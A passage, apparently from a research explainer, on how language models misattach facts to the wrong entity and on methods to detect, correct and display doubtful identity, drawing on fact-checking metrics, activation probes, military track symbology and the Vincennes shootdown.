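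The time needed for checking also depends on which facts people check. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 summaries of 20 facts each, checking every fact at 33 seconds per fact would take 183 hours. Checking only the summaries of the 50 patients whose names resemble another patient's would take about nine hours, and all ten errors in that example were in those summaries. A hospital can find similar names automatically, but it's harder to list every pair of patients that a model might confuse for other reasons.

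Showing people an identifier does not guarantee that they will use it. In earlier research on the Moses illusion, moving the name to the front of a statement and asking whether the statement was true cut the error rate from 52.3% to 26.5%, so about half of the errors remained even with the name in the most prominent place. The identifier must also still belong to the right entity. Captain Rogers, by his own account, asked about the airliner by number, and the operator looked up exactly that number.

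## How can a misbinding be detected and corrected?

Few overseers have time to compare every sentence of a report with its sources, but software can. This catches misbindings only if it tests whether each fact is true of the entity the sentence is about. Some checks use only the text. Others examine the model's activations, which sometimes contain the right pairing even when the model's answer is wrong, and can use that pairing to change the answer.

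### Holding a biography to one person

FActScore gave the biography of "Dick Hanley" full marks because each fact could find support on a page about any man of that name. Chiang and Lee changed this in their own score, D-FActScore. It first sorts the facts into groups, putting two facts together if a reader with no other knowledge would take them to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group and checks the group's facts against that page alone:

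D-FActScore = facts supported by their own group's page / all facts

Suppose a biography contains ten facts that seem to describe one man, but seven come from the swimmer's page and three from the footballer's. Its FActScore is 100% and its D-FActScore is 70%. If the text made clear that it described two men, the facts would form two groups and both scores would be 100%.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people with Wikipedia pages. They gave models five retrieved passages per name and asked for a biography. Human annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

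| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on the old score but lower on the new one. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at distinguishing entities that share a name.

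They also had GPT-3.5 do the grouping and checking. It ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it was more lenient. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 16.4 points with human annotators and only 8.9 with GPT-3.5, so the automatic version missed nearly half of the penalty for merging.

D-FActScore can detect a biography that merges different people, but not one that is entirely about the wrong person. It chooses whichever page best fits the facts, so a biography of the wrong Dick Hanley would score 100%. It also relies on Wikipedia already having a separate page for each person. On the open web, a checker would first have to work out which pages describe the same person, for example by following links from a professional profile to a personal homepage. That step may be what failed for Ashley MacIsaac.

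### Settling the entity before testing the fact

Another approach is to rewrite each claim so that it identifies its subject. A biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson might contain the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986." Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a page about a different Ann Jansson could confirm the claim. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) add only enough detail to identify the person, in this case "the Swedish footballer". Adding her birth date and club would make the claim harder to confirm, since many pages about the footballer mention neither.

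Their method first asks a language model whether it knows of several people with the name and, if so, what kind of detail would separate them. The model then adds that detail, and a separate checker compares the claim with the candidates' pages. Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's data. They counted a verdict as correct only if it agreed with the human label and rested on the right person's page:

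| How the claim was prepared | All claims | Claims people judged unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Gunjal and Durrett's method | 74.7% | 38.8% |

Rewriting helped, but even with the best method, the checker still passed about 61% of the unsupported claims. The first step also depends on the model's existing knowledge, which may include two Dick Hanleys but can't include the fact that a hospital has two patients called Maria Santos. The hospital would have to supply the list of possible namesakes.

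Later methods include similar steps. *DnDScore* (2024) splits a text into claims and adds whatever is needed to identify the entities and events in each. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) has a model consider whether a group of readers would agree on what a sentence refers to. If they probably would not, the model declines to rewrite it. In a harbour report about two ships, a checker built this way would set aside "The captain has asked for a tug" if it could mean either captain. If the sentence clearly referred to one ship, the checker would look for the fact only in that ship's record.

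A simpler option is to ask a strong model to compare the summary with the source and find wrong links. *DIAL-SUMMER* tested this on 192 conversation summaries whose errors occurred naturally. In one example of wrong linking, a recipe with roasted beets and potato salad becomes one with roasted potato and beet salad. The test used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on summaries with and without the error, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 69% on wrong linking and 71% on swapped or misnamed speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 54% and 73%. Today's models may do better, but these results give little reason to rely on a model that hasn't been tested for this task.

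Testing a judge requires examples with known errors. *InFi-Check* (2026) creates some by swapping entities, for instance changing an actress's last stage role from *My Fair Lady* to *Bless This House*. Such errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as planted errors were in the logs of failed agents.

Filters that use less compute look for details that seem out of place. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) scored the individual entities in 500 summaries this way and concluded that its signal tracks unsupported details, not whether the text relates the entities correctly. A text that swaps facts between two entities would easily pass such a filter, because every name and fact in it comes from the source.

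### Exchanging the names

A checker can sometimes detect an error without knowing the right answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes metamorphic testing, in which a tester runs a program on related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. For example, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not change the sentiment a program detects. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) lists many such rules, including some where replacing names should produce an equivalent answer.

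To test for misbinding, one can exchange two names throughout the source and see whether the summary follows. Let *x* be the source, *f*(*x*) its summary and π the operation that exchanges the names. The test requires

*f*(π(*x*)) = π(*f*(*x*))

so the summary of the altered source should match the original summary with its names exchanged.

Suppose the source reads: "The *Halden* needs a pilot. The *Corvina* has a fire in the engine room." After the exchange, the *Corvina* needs the pilot and the *Halden* is on fire. A second useful test keeps the names and reverses the order of the sentences, which should leave the summary's facts unchanged. The table shows which ship three imaginary summarisers would report as on fire:

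| Summariser | Original | Names exchanged | Sentences reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly | *Corvina* | *Halden* (consistent) | *Corvina* (consistent) |
| Always names the *Halden* | *Halden* | *Halden* (inconsistent) | *Halden* (consistent) |
| Always names the first ship mentioned | *Halden* | *Corvina* (consistent) | *Corvina* (inconsistent) |

The last summariser passes that test even though it is wrong both before and after the name exchange, because its two errors are consistent. Language models rely partly on order of mention, so exchanging names without also changing the order could miss an important class of errors.

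Many errors are less regular. Suppose a model confuses the two ships at random in 5% of its summaries. The original and second summaries will disagree 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). The test catches 95% of the original summaries that confuse the ships, but in half of the disagreements the error is in the second summary. A disagreement is therefore a reason to check the source rather than reverse the names in the report. With ten ships, a tester doesn't have to try all 45 pairs separately, because one altered source can give every ship the next ship's name.

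Exchanging names can be awkward because the program also has to change abbreviations and descriptions such as "the tanker", and exchanging two famous people may produce a source that contradicts what the model learned in training. Comparing the outputs is even harder. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) includes a rule that exchanging two entities in a one-way relation should reverse the predicted relation. Its software ran about 560,000 tests of 36 rules on three language models, using a similarity score to judge whether outputs matched. The paper warns that this score becomes part of the standard of correctness. This is especially risky for misbinding, because a correct summary and one with the facts swapped contain almost the same words. It would be safer to extract the pairs of ship and fact from both summaries and compare those.

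The nearest measured relative of this test looks for omissions. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source, leave the summary alone, and measure how much less likely a language model finds the summary:

Δ = *ℓ*(summary | original source) − *ℓ*(summary | altered source)

Here *ℓ* is the average log probability of the summary's tokens. If the summary includes the fact, changing it in the source should make the summary less likely, so Δ should be large. If the summary omits the fact, Δ should be small.

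The results are *AUROC* scores, which here give the probability that a randomly chosen summary with an omission gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen one without. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On 80 pairs of summaries, averaging over several altered facts gave 0.76 to 0.83 with four open models, compared with 0.64 for the best text-only method. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also affected the summary's probability. After subtracting that effect, a version of the method that alters a single fact scored only 0.59 to 0.62, down from 0.71 to 0.78, so much of the signal came from wording.

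The same formula could test a binding if the two ships' names were exchanged in the altered source. A correct summary should then give a positive Δ, and a summary that swaps the ships should give a negative one. Exchanging the names might reduce the problem with wording because the source keeps the same words, but Karkehabadi and colleagues did not test this. The test would also fail whenever the scoring model itself confused the ships.

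### Reading the pairs from the activations

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to extract a model's whole set of pairs without relying on its answers. They used texts about two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Ordinary probes identified the names and attributes. To pair them, the researchers looked for the part of the activations that carries the binding tags described earlier. They erased the difference between the two people's tags, which reduced the model's answers about who lived where to chance, and then found which small changes to the activations restored the right answers. Fifty of 5,120 directions were enough to pair the names and attributes, with each attribute assigned to the name it matched best along those directions.

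They trained the probes on simple templates and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. A result counted as an exact match only if all six pairs were right:

| Text | Probes | Asking the model | Probes, after a misleading instruction | Asking the model, after a misleading instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 98% | 7% |
| Stories | 55% | 93% | 55% | 4% |
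| Spanish | 26% | 40% | 24% | 6% |

The misleading instruction was "Always answer the opposite." In ordinary use, asking the model directly worked better than using the probes. The probes helped when something had corrupted the model's answers but not its reading of the text.

Exact match is a strict standard, so the researchers also measured overlap, dividing the number of correct pairs by the number of distinct pairs in the probe's list and the true list combined. Overlap was 0.90 in the stories. A probe that found every word but paired them at random would typically get three of six right, for an overlap of 3/9 = 0.33. The researchers measured 0.33 on the templates when they replaced the fifty directions with random ones.

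The model was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The method needed a fixed list of possible names and attributes. With three people in the text, the measure no longer clearly separated the second from the third, which is a serious weakness for monitoring an assistant that reports on dozens of entities.

### When the right pairing survives a wrong answer

Ravulapalli and colleagues used a narrower task, the lists of obligations described earlier. Each trial paired eight nouns with action words, then added 64 random tokens before the question. They trained a probe for each of the 16 models, ranging from 410 million to 14 billion parameters. They used a third of the trials for training, another third to choose the best layer, and the rest to measure accuracy, because choosing among dozens of layers and measuring accuracy on the same trials would have inflated the result.

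Two models made too few errors to study. For the other 14, the probe recovered the right obligation in an average of 32.1% of the questions the model got wrong. That is 19.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.1 to 29.6) above the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight obligations at random. The rate ranged from 8% for the smallest model to 65% for OPT-1.3B.

A probe might reach such scores by detecting only which obligations were in the list, or which came last. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept each list fixed and asked about all eight nouns. A probe that didn't use the question would give the same answer every time and score 12.5%. Their probes averaged 37.1 percentage points higher.

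In about two-thirds of the wrong answers, though, the probe did not find the right pairing either. No one can tell from the probe alone which wrong answers are recoverable.

### Turning disagreement into a warning

The probe's confidence is a poor warning by itself, because a probe can be confident and right while the model is wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues therefore gave its confidence a sign:

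*c* = + confidence if the probe and the model agree, − confidence if they disagree

If the probe is 90% confident that the *Halden*'s obligation is "inspect", the answer "inspect" scores +0.9 and "repair" scores −0.9. A lower score makes an answer more suspect.

They compared this with the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest-scoring answers. The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one. The signed score improved AUROC by 0.079 on average (interval 0.036 to 0.126). If the model's own confidence ranked 75 out of 100 such pairs correctly, the signed score would rank about 83 correctly. The probe's confidence without the sign improved AUROC by only 0.003.

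A probe may still be unnecessary. *Predictive entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero if one answer has all the probability, and highest if every answer is equally likely. The signed score beat entropy by an average of 0.025, but the interval ran from −0.025 to 0.078, so the true difference could be zero or negative. The signed score did better on nine of the 16 models and worse on seven. Entropy requires only the probabilities of the answers, not a trained probe or access to activations, so it is the sensible first choice when the answer is a single word from a known list. It is harder to use on a written report, because a model can spread its probability over many wordings of the same fact.

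The probes transferred to somewhat different texts. On six models, a probe trained once kept an average advantage of 0.100 over the model's own confidence when the researchers changed the vocabulary, the filler text or the amount of filler.

### Pushing the answer towards the probe

When the probe's answer differs from the model's, it can also be used to correct the model. Ravulapalli and colleagues averaged the activations for each possible obligation over the training trials. If the model was about to answer "repair" and the probe's answer was "inspect", they shifted the activations at the last token in the direction from the "repair" average to the "inspect" average, then let the remaining layers run as usual. If the two answers matched, they changed nothing. The method never used the correct answer.

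This experiment had six pairs per list and a longer filler that resembled code. Accuracy rose in all eight models tested, by 0.168 on average, with an interval of 0.066 to 0.280. Five of the models show how much the effect varied:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% |
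| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 6% |

Random pushes of the same size repaired only 2% to 18% of wrong answers, so the direction of the push mattered. The probe was not the only limit on repairs, because in DeepSeek-Coder even a push towards the known correct answer repaired just 18%.

The broken answers matter more as a model improves, because it has more right answers to lose. If a model's accuracy is *a*, and the method repairs a share *r* of wrong answers and breaks a share *b* of right ones, it helps only when

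(1 − *a*)*r* > *ab*

For every 1,000 questions to Qwen2.5-14B, the method repaired about 57 answers and broke about 53. If a model is already right 98% of the time, a method improves its accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it repairs is more than 49 times the share of correct answers it breaks. A method that repaired half of the errors could break no more than about 1% of the correct answers.

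The experiment provides the least evidence about strong models. On the eight-pair task, Qwen2.5-14B was right 97.9% of the time and made about four errors in each set of 200 test trials, too few to estimate how often the right pairing survives when the answer is wrong. The method also needs access to activations, which outside users of most commercial models don't have, and the researchers have not tried it on a real agent's work. For a strong model, it makes more sense to consult the source when there is a disagreement than to change the answer automatically.

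### Correcting a track or giving it a new number

Video trackers face the same choice between making a correction that may be wrong and giving up a label. *The Detection and Rectification for Identity-Switch Based on the Unfalsified Control* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a tracker that gives each person a number and records how they look. If two pedestrians cross paths and their numbers switch, each will look different from the record for their new number. The tracker flags a switch once a measure of this difference has stayed above a threshold for more than ten frames. In one video, a switch occurred at frame 40 and the tracker detected it at frame 53.

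It then searches the current frame for someone who looks almost exactly as the tracked person did before the switch. If it finds a match, it restores the number, and otherwise it gives the track a new one. Unlike a tracker that keeps several hypotheses, it has no alternative history to return to, so it has to infer the error from the change in appearance.

On a standard set of pedestrian videos, it detected 51.6% of 554 switches. It corrected 23.1% and assigned new numbers to the other 76.9%. These shares add up to 100%, so they presumably refer to the detected switches, which would mean that it restored the right number in about 12% of all cases. A new number does not recover the lost identity, but it keeps further facts from being attached to the wrong one. An assistant could similarly detach a doubtful fact from a ship's name until someone has checked it.

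The comparison is limited because the tracker works only when people look different, and a log's entries for two ships may have nothing like appearance to tell them apart. The threshold that worked in one video also had to be changed for another.

### Facts that change as the text goes on

A harbour log changes when the crew puts out the fire or a later entry moves the pilot from one ship to another. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested lists in which a later instruction overwrote a pairing, and lists in which a pairing held only within a stated part of the text. On wrong answers, the probe now recovered the right obligation about as often as guessing would. They give figures only for Pythia-1.4B, which are 30.7% for overwritten pairings and 28.4% for limited ones. They do not state how many pairs these lists contained, so the figures can't be compared with the earlier baseline of 12.5%.

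Telling the model in the prompt that later instructions took priority did not help. Accuracy was 22.1% with the rule and 24.9% without it, so the model was not failing simply because it was unaware of the rule.

This is a serious gap, because live reports consist largely of updates. If a probe cannot read the current pairing from the activations, neither a warning based on disagreement nor a push towards the probe's answer would be reliable. However, in the earlier experiments by Guo and colleagues, probes could often recover a variable's current value from Qwen2.5-7B when the model gave an old one. The difference may come from the model, the task or the way the researchers trained the probes.

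Tang and colleagues found a more specific repair. In their experiments with boxes, removing a pill from one box could make a model treat a pill in another box as removed too. In cases where they knew the model had failed, they erased the "removed" signal at the word for the object. At the best layer, this restored the missing object in 73% of cases with CodeLlama-13B and 74% with Llama-3.1-70B. When an object was removed and then put back, the repair fixed only 24% of CodeLlama's failures, because the model also had to get the order of events right. In real use, nobody would know in advance which cases to repair, and erasing the signal in other cases could restore objects that really were gone.

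Their results also suggest why reasoning step by step helps. The signal that ties a removal to a particular box fades as more operations follow, and writing down intermediate states means the model has to maintain that signal over less text. For a long log, as the parcel-tracing test suggested, it is even safer to use ordinary software to work out the current state.

### Prompt formats and training

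Repeating the relevant pairing just before the question can help, even without changing any activations. Ravulapalli and colleagues did this with the probe's answer and raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 percentage points across six models. DeepSeek-Coder rose from 27.9% to 68.7%, but the strongest model, OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, fell from 94.1% to 88.8%. When they inserted a wrong obligation in the same format, accuracy fell in all 18 runs, so the gain came from the content rather than the extra line. Restating facts near the question is therefore useful when they come from a reliable record, but risky when they are uncertain, because a wrong guess can lower accuracy.

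More distinctive labels do not always fix misbinding. Chiang and Lee kept Wikipedia page titles in their prompts, including descriptions such as "(Swimmer)", and the open models still merged namesakes. Giving the models worked examples with ambiguous names did not reliably help either. When the examples used ambiguous names instead of unambiguous ones, Llama-2-13b-chat's automatic score rose from 83.2% to 86.0%, while Tulu's fell from 90.2% to 88.5%. Each example answer described only one person, so it did not show the models how to write about two namesakes without mixing them.

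Training data can also target misbinding. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) starts with a passage and a question whose answer is a named entity. It replaces that entity throughout the passage with another of the same type, which becomes the correct answer. This is meant to train models to follow the passage instead of their memory, and it addresses one cause of misbinding, in which a model fills a gap with something it learned about another entity. But the replacement normally comes from outside the passage, so models get little practice in telling apart two entities within it. Swapping two entities that both appear in the passage, and asking about each, would train that skill more directly.

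None of these experiments compared names alone with unique identifiers or structured records. One reason to use identifiers is that software can easily check them. If the assistant must copy a ship's registration number from the log beside each claim, a short program can look up the record and check whether the fact belongs to that ship, so the harbour master doesn't have to compare the numbers by hand. The program would detect the error if the model attributed a fire on the *Corvina* to the *Halden*, but not if a radio call had already been logged under the wrong ship.

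## How should a report or display show that identity is uncertain?

Checking a registration number settles many doubtful links, but not when the radio caller never gave a clear name or number. The report then has to show the harbour master that the ship's identity is in doubt, in a way that leads to a better decision. Military displays had to show uncertain identities for aircraft and ships long before language models existed.

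### Seven labels for a track

NATO and the United States share a graded scale of identity. The Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2014), a US standard for symbols on maps and screens, takes its definitions from a NATO agreement. In that edition, which the 2022 edition has since replaced, a track can have one of seven main labels:

| Label | Meaning | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Has not yet gone through identification | Yellow |
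| Unknown | Evaluated but not identified | Yellow |
| Assumed friend | Characteristics, behaviour or origin suggest a friend | Cyan |
| Friend | Belongs to a friendly nation, faction or group | Cyan |
| Neutral | Neither supports nor opposes friendly forces | Green |
| Suspect | Potentially hostile | Red |
| Hostile | A threat to friendly forces | Red |

The shape of the frame around a symbol repeats what the colour shows. A dotted black-and-white frame marks the provisional labels: pending, assumed friend and suspect. An operator can therefore see at a glance that a red symbol with this frame is only a suspect, without interpreting a percentage. Even a "hostile" label does not necessarily mean that anyone may fire.

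Some rarer labels combine a suspicion with evidence against it. A "zombie" is a suspect aircraft that follows air traffic control rules or a recognised traffic pattern. Iran Air Flight 655 would have fitted that description because it was flying inside a commercial air corridor, but the *Vincennes* crew first labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". "Zombie" would have shown that there might be an innocent explanation, but not that the evidence for an F-14 had probably come from another aircraft's transponder.

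### Is it still the same object?

Each label shows how sure somebody is about what kind of object a track represents, but not how sure they are that the track still represents the same object. Suppose a track labelled "friend" passes so close to one labelled "hostile" that the tracker can't tell them apart afterwards. Leaving the labels alone would show more confidence than the evidence supports, but changing both to "unknown" would hide the fact that one of the two is hostile.

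Operators can add text and graphics around a symbol to show the area where the object probably is, the time of a report, and ratings of the report's source and credibility. A rating of B2, for example, means the source is usually reliable and the report is probably true. But the standard's general list of these additions has no field for the chance that a track has switched to a different object.

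The rating doesn't fill that gap. The military code that reached the *Vincennes* was probably a genuine reply from a working transponder, so it could have earned a good rating and still belonged to a different aircraft. An operator could type "MAY BE TRACK 4131" into a 20-character comment field, but only if he already suspected a mix-up.

Farrell's method for combat identification does keep track of this doubt. When two tracks become impossible to tell apart, it gives both of them a combined estimate until new evidence separates them. Let *m*₁(*X*) be the belief that one piece of evidence assigns to a set of possibilities *X*, and *m*₂(*Y*) the belief that another assigns to a set *Y*. There are two ways to combine them:

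evidence about the same track: *m*(*A*) = sum of *m*₁(*X*) × *m*₂(*Y*) wherever *X* ∩ *Y* = *A*

unclear which track: *m*(*A*) = sum of *m*₁(*X*) × *m*₂(*Y*) wherever *X* ∪ *Y* = *A*

Suppose every aircraft in the area is a fighter, an airliner or a helicopter. Before two tracks cross, the evidence on one assigns 0.9 to "fighter" and leaves 0.1 for "any of the three". The evidence on the other assigns 0.8 to "airliner" and leaves 0.2 for "any of the three". After the crossing, the second formula gives each track a belief of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in "fighter or airliner" and 0.28 in "any of the three", which is a fair description of what is known about each one.

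The first formula would treat both pieces of evidence as describing one aircraft. They contradict each other, so the formula would assign 0.72 of the belief to no possibility. A program that ignored this contradiction and rescaled the rest would give each track a belief of 0.64 in "fighter", although one of them is probably an airliner.

A display could label both symbols "fighter or airliner" and join them with a line until someone tells them apart. This is a proposal, but the Department of Defense standard already includes a line that connects two symbols and follows them as they move.

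### The large screen aboard the *Vincennes*

Admiral Crowe suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display as part of a broader criticism. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, he wrote that he and the Secretary of Defense had visited a mock-up of the ship's combat system, and that to their "inexperienced eyes" the captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Crowe wanted the vital data on the large display so that the captain and his main assistants would not have to look back and forth between screens.

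He also recommended that crews have a formal process for designating targets in areas where airliners fly. He wanted a senior officer to confirm or reject important reports, such as one of falling altitude, especially when they arrive just as the captain is about to fire.

These changes address the altitude reports better than the mistaken identity. The word "ascending" beside the airliner's symbol, on the same screen that displayed "F-14", would have contradicted the spoken reports. With the word there, the captain would not have had to ask about the aircraft by number. But it would not have shown anyone that the number 4474 now belonged to a US Navy jet, or that the label "F-14" came from a single radio reply. Crowe offered these changes as ideas to examine after an accident, not as tested designs.

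### Blurred icons

Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested whether a symbol's appearance can show doubt about what it represents. They used degraded or blended icons for radar contacts that might be friendly or hostile. Participants first sorted and ranked five sets of icons by how uncertain they looked, and did this well enough for the researchers to keep three sets for further testing. Other participants then had to identify contacts on a simulated radar screen using degraded icons alone, degraded icons with probabilities, or ordinary icons with probabilities. Those who saw only the degraded icons did better than the others on some measures and as well on the rest.

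The number therefore added nothing to a well-chosen picture, at least in this task. In *Displaying uncertainty*, a later set of experiments, the format also made little difference, but people performed better when the display distinguished finer levels of uncertainty. A single "uncertain" badge may therefore leave out information that people could use. Both results concern uncertainty in general or doubt about a category, and neither study tested whether people can recognise from an icon that two contacts may have been swapped.

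Written reports usually express doubt about a ship's identity with words such as "probably". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that readers differ widely in how much doubt they take such words to express, and that most models hedge poorly unless prompted or trained to do it well. A harbour master who reads "probably the *Corvina*" can't tell whether the model would be right six times in ten or nine times in ten. The model's reason for writing "probably" is more useful to him because he can judge it himself.

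### When an AI system admits doubt

The closest experiment to an assistant picking the wrong entity is in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). In a puzzle, a person sees a target pattern of four pieces and describes the pieces to an AI system, which has to find them among 24 similar ones and place them. If the person asks for "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces match, the system may choose the wrong one, and the person can't see the choice. The researchers showed recordings of this puzzle to 210 people and asked how likely it was that the system had picked the right piece, and how they would respond.

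When people read only the system's original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements and could not tell them from the right ones. The messages were often vague, and some repeated the person's own description. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece and expressed doubt whenever the placement was wrong. With these changes, people accepted only 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones. They detected errors about as well as people who could see the board. The descriptions added about five words to each message.

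This is the best result that expressing doubt could achieve, because the researchers knew which placements were wrong. In another version, doubt appeared where the model itself was uncertain, and the researchers concluded that such warnings could do more harm than good. The model's uncertainty was higher for a wrong placement than for a right one only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

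A rule that expressed doubt about 55% of wrong placements and 45% of right ones would be equally weak. If 53% of placements were right, as in one of the researchers' tests, a doubted placement would have a 52% chance of being wrong, compared with 47% for placements overall. People who rejected every doubted placement would reject nearly as many right ones as wrong ones.

The models' stated uncertainty also barely changed when the researchers added pieces that could be confused with the right one, which is the situation most likely to cause misbinding. The error rate rose from 19% to 50%. When instructions became vaguer, by contrast, stated uncertainty rose from the equivalent of choosing among about four equally likely pieces to choosing among 16, as the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. Only 3.5% to 16.7% of the instructions prompted a request for clarification.

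A system that flags uncertain identity only when the model's output expresses doubt will miss many lookalikes. A better trigger might be a search of the records for similar names, neighbouring entries or recent changes of number, which ordinary software can run without a confidence estimate from the model.

### Doubt that people overuse or ignore

Expressing doubt without pointing to particular errors can make people too cautious. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people less likely to accept answers but didn't make their decisions more accurate. People presumably rejected right answers along with wrong ones, a problem called under-reliance.

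*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research finding that confidence scores bring people's trust closer to a system's real accuracy but don't improve their decisions, because people can't tell which answers with the same score are right. If an assistant identifies ten ships with 70% confidence each, and its scores are accurate, the harbour master can expect about three errors but doesn't know which identifications are wrong.

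People may also ignore an assistant's stated doubt if it has usually been right before. In another study that Poelitz and colleagues cite, an AI system's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy people had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. If an assistant has named the right ship fifty times, people may believe it the next time even if it reports that it is unsure.

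Where the doubt appears also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment on decisions made with a language model's help, compared uncertainty shown for individual tokens, for relations and for the whole answer. Token-level uncertainty made people agree with the AI more often. Relation-level uncertainty, presumably the closest to marking a doubtful link between a ship and a fire, made people less confident in their final answers, but they also clicked fewer links, made fewer web searches and reported relying more on the AI.

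When a report or display highlights a fact that may be attached to the wrong entity, readers may assume that somebody has already checked it. A notice that identity is uncertain should therefore tell them what to check and where.

Training people to trust the right amount is not an easy alternative. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback intended to calibrate people's trust did not help them use automated advice more accurately or add to the benefit of making the system more transparent.

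### Separating "who" from "what"

A single confidence score can hide which part of a statement is doubtful. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a ship is on fire and, if so, 80% sure that it is the *Corvina*. The chance that the *Corvina* is on fire is then 0.99 × 0.80, or about 79%. The score would be the same if the assistant were 80% sure of the fire and 99% sure of the ship.

In the first case, the harbour master should send the fire tug and find out which ship needs it. In the second, he should ask the *Corvina* whether the smoke is really from a fire. Farrell makes the same distinction for aircraft, using "uncertainty" for imprecise evidence about an object and "ambiguity" for doubt about which object the evidence belongs to.

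### Six rules

The accidents and experiments suggest six rules for reports and displays. Several are still proposals, because nobody has shown that they reduce misbinding in practice.

| Rule | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Give each entity a permanent identifier and never reuse it | A registration number beside each ship's name | Proposal, based on the reuse of 4474 |
| Show a notice when an identifier changes or records merge | "Track 4131, formerly 4474" | Proposal, based on the lack of an alert aboard the *Vincennes* |
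| State confidence in "who" and "what" separately | "Fire certain, ship uncertain" | Proposal, based on Farrell's distinction |
| Name the runner-up and the detail that would decide | "Or the *Halden*. Ask for the registration number" | Partly tested: precise descriptions with well-aimed doubt helped in the puzzle study |
| Give the date of the last identity check | "Site last confirmed as military in 2012" | Proposal, based on Minab |
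| Give a source for each link | The recording in which the caller identifies the ship | Mixed evidence on sources and citations |

A permanent identifier is useful only if people can see it. The *Vincennes*' computer had a permanent number for the airliner, but operators worked with a different number, which changed. A display could keep the short number, which is easier to say over a radio, and use the permanent one for every lookup. If somebody typed 4474 shortly after it had been reassigned, the system could prompt them to choose between the A-6 and the aircraft that had the number a few minutes earlier.

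A report should give the date of the last identity check, which may be much older than the last edit. A clerk might correct a postcode in a target's record this year even though nobody has checked what stands there in ten years. For moving objects, the report also has to mention any time since the check when the object could have been confused with another. "Identified at 06:50" is misleading if the track passed close to another at 06:52. The correction about the school in Minab was in an unconnected system. Showing the date of the last check would not have delivered that correction, but it could have prompted somebody to look for one.

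Access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, according to research cited in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), but citations can also increase trust without justifying it. A link to a page that only mentions a fire is weak support for a claim about the *Corvina*. The link should open at the words that connect the fire to the ship.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri's stricter action gate records this kind of provenance for each choice an agent makes. The agent can also use these details when it asks a question.

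### A good question

Suresh Babu and Indukuri recommend short, specific questions that use what the system already knows about the candidates. "Which Alex do you mean?" makes the user do all the work, and the user may not realise that there are two. This version is better:

> Should I send this to Alex Chen (launch team), Alex Kumar (customer success) or someone else?

The teams are there to distinguish the two men. "Someone else" is an addition to their example, and an old puzzle that Farrell retells shows why it is useful. Two doctors each think there is a 1% chance that a patient's headache is a stroke, but one thinks it is 99% likely to be a migraine and the other thinks it is 99% likely to be an allergy. Under two standard ways of combining evidence, the patient is certainly having a stroke, because that is the only diagnosis both doctors allow. The method Farrell prefers assigns 99.99%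 to something neither doctor considered. An agent that compares only two people called Alex can make the same mistake if the user meant a third.

Asking the user whom they meant works because they know the answer. The harbour master doesn't know which ship is on fire, so if the assistant asked him "the *Halden* or the *Corvina*?", he could only guess. It has to ask the ships' crews instead. An assistant should therefore work out whether the doubt is about what the user meant or about what happened, and ask someone who knows the answer.

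### A briefing rewritten

The briefing about the two ships included these sentences:

> The *Halden*, carrying grain, has a fire in the engine room. The *Corvina*, carrying fuel oil, needs a pilot.

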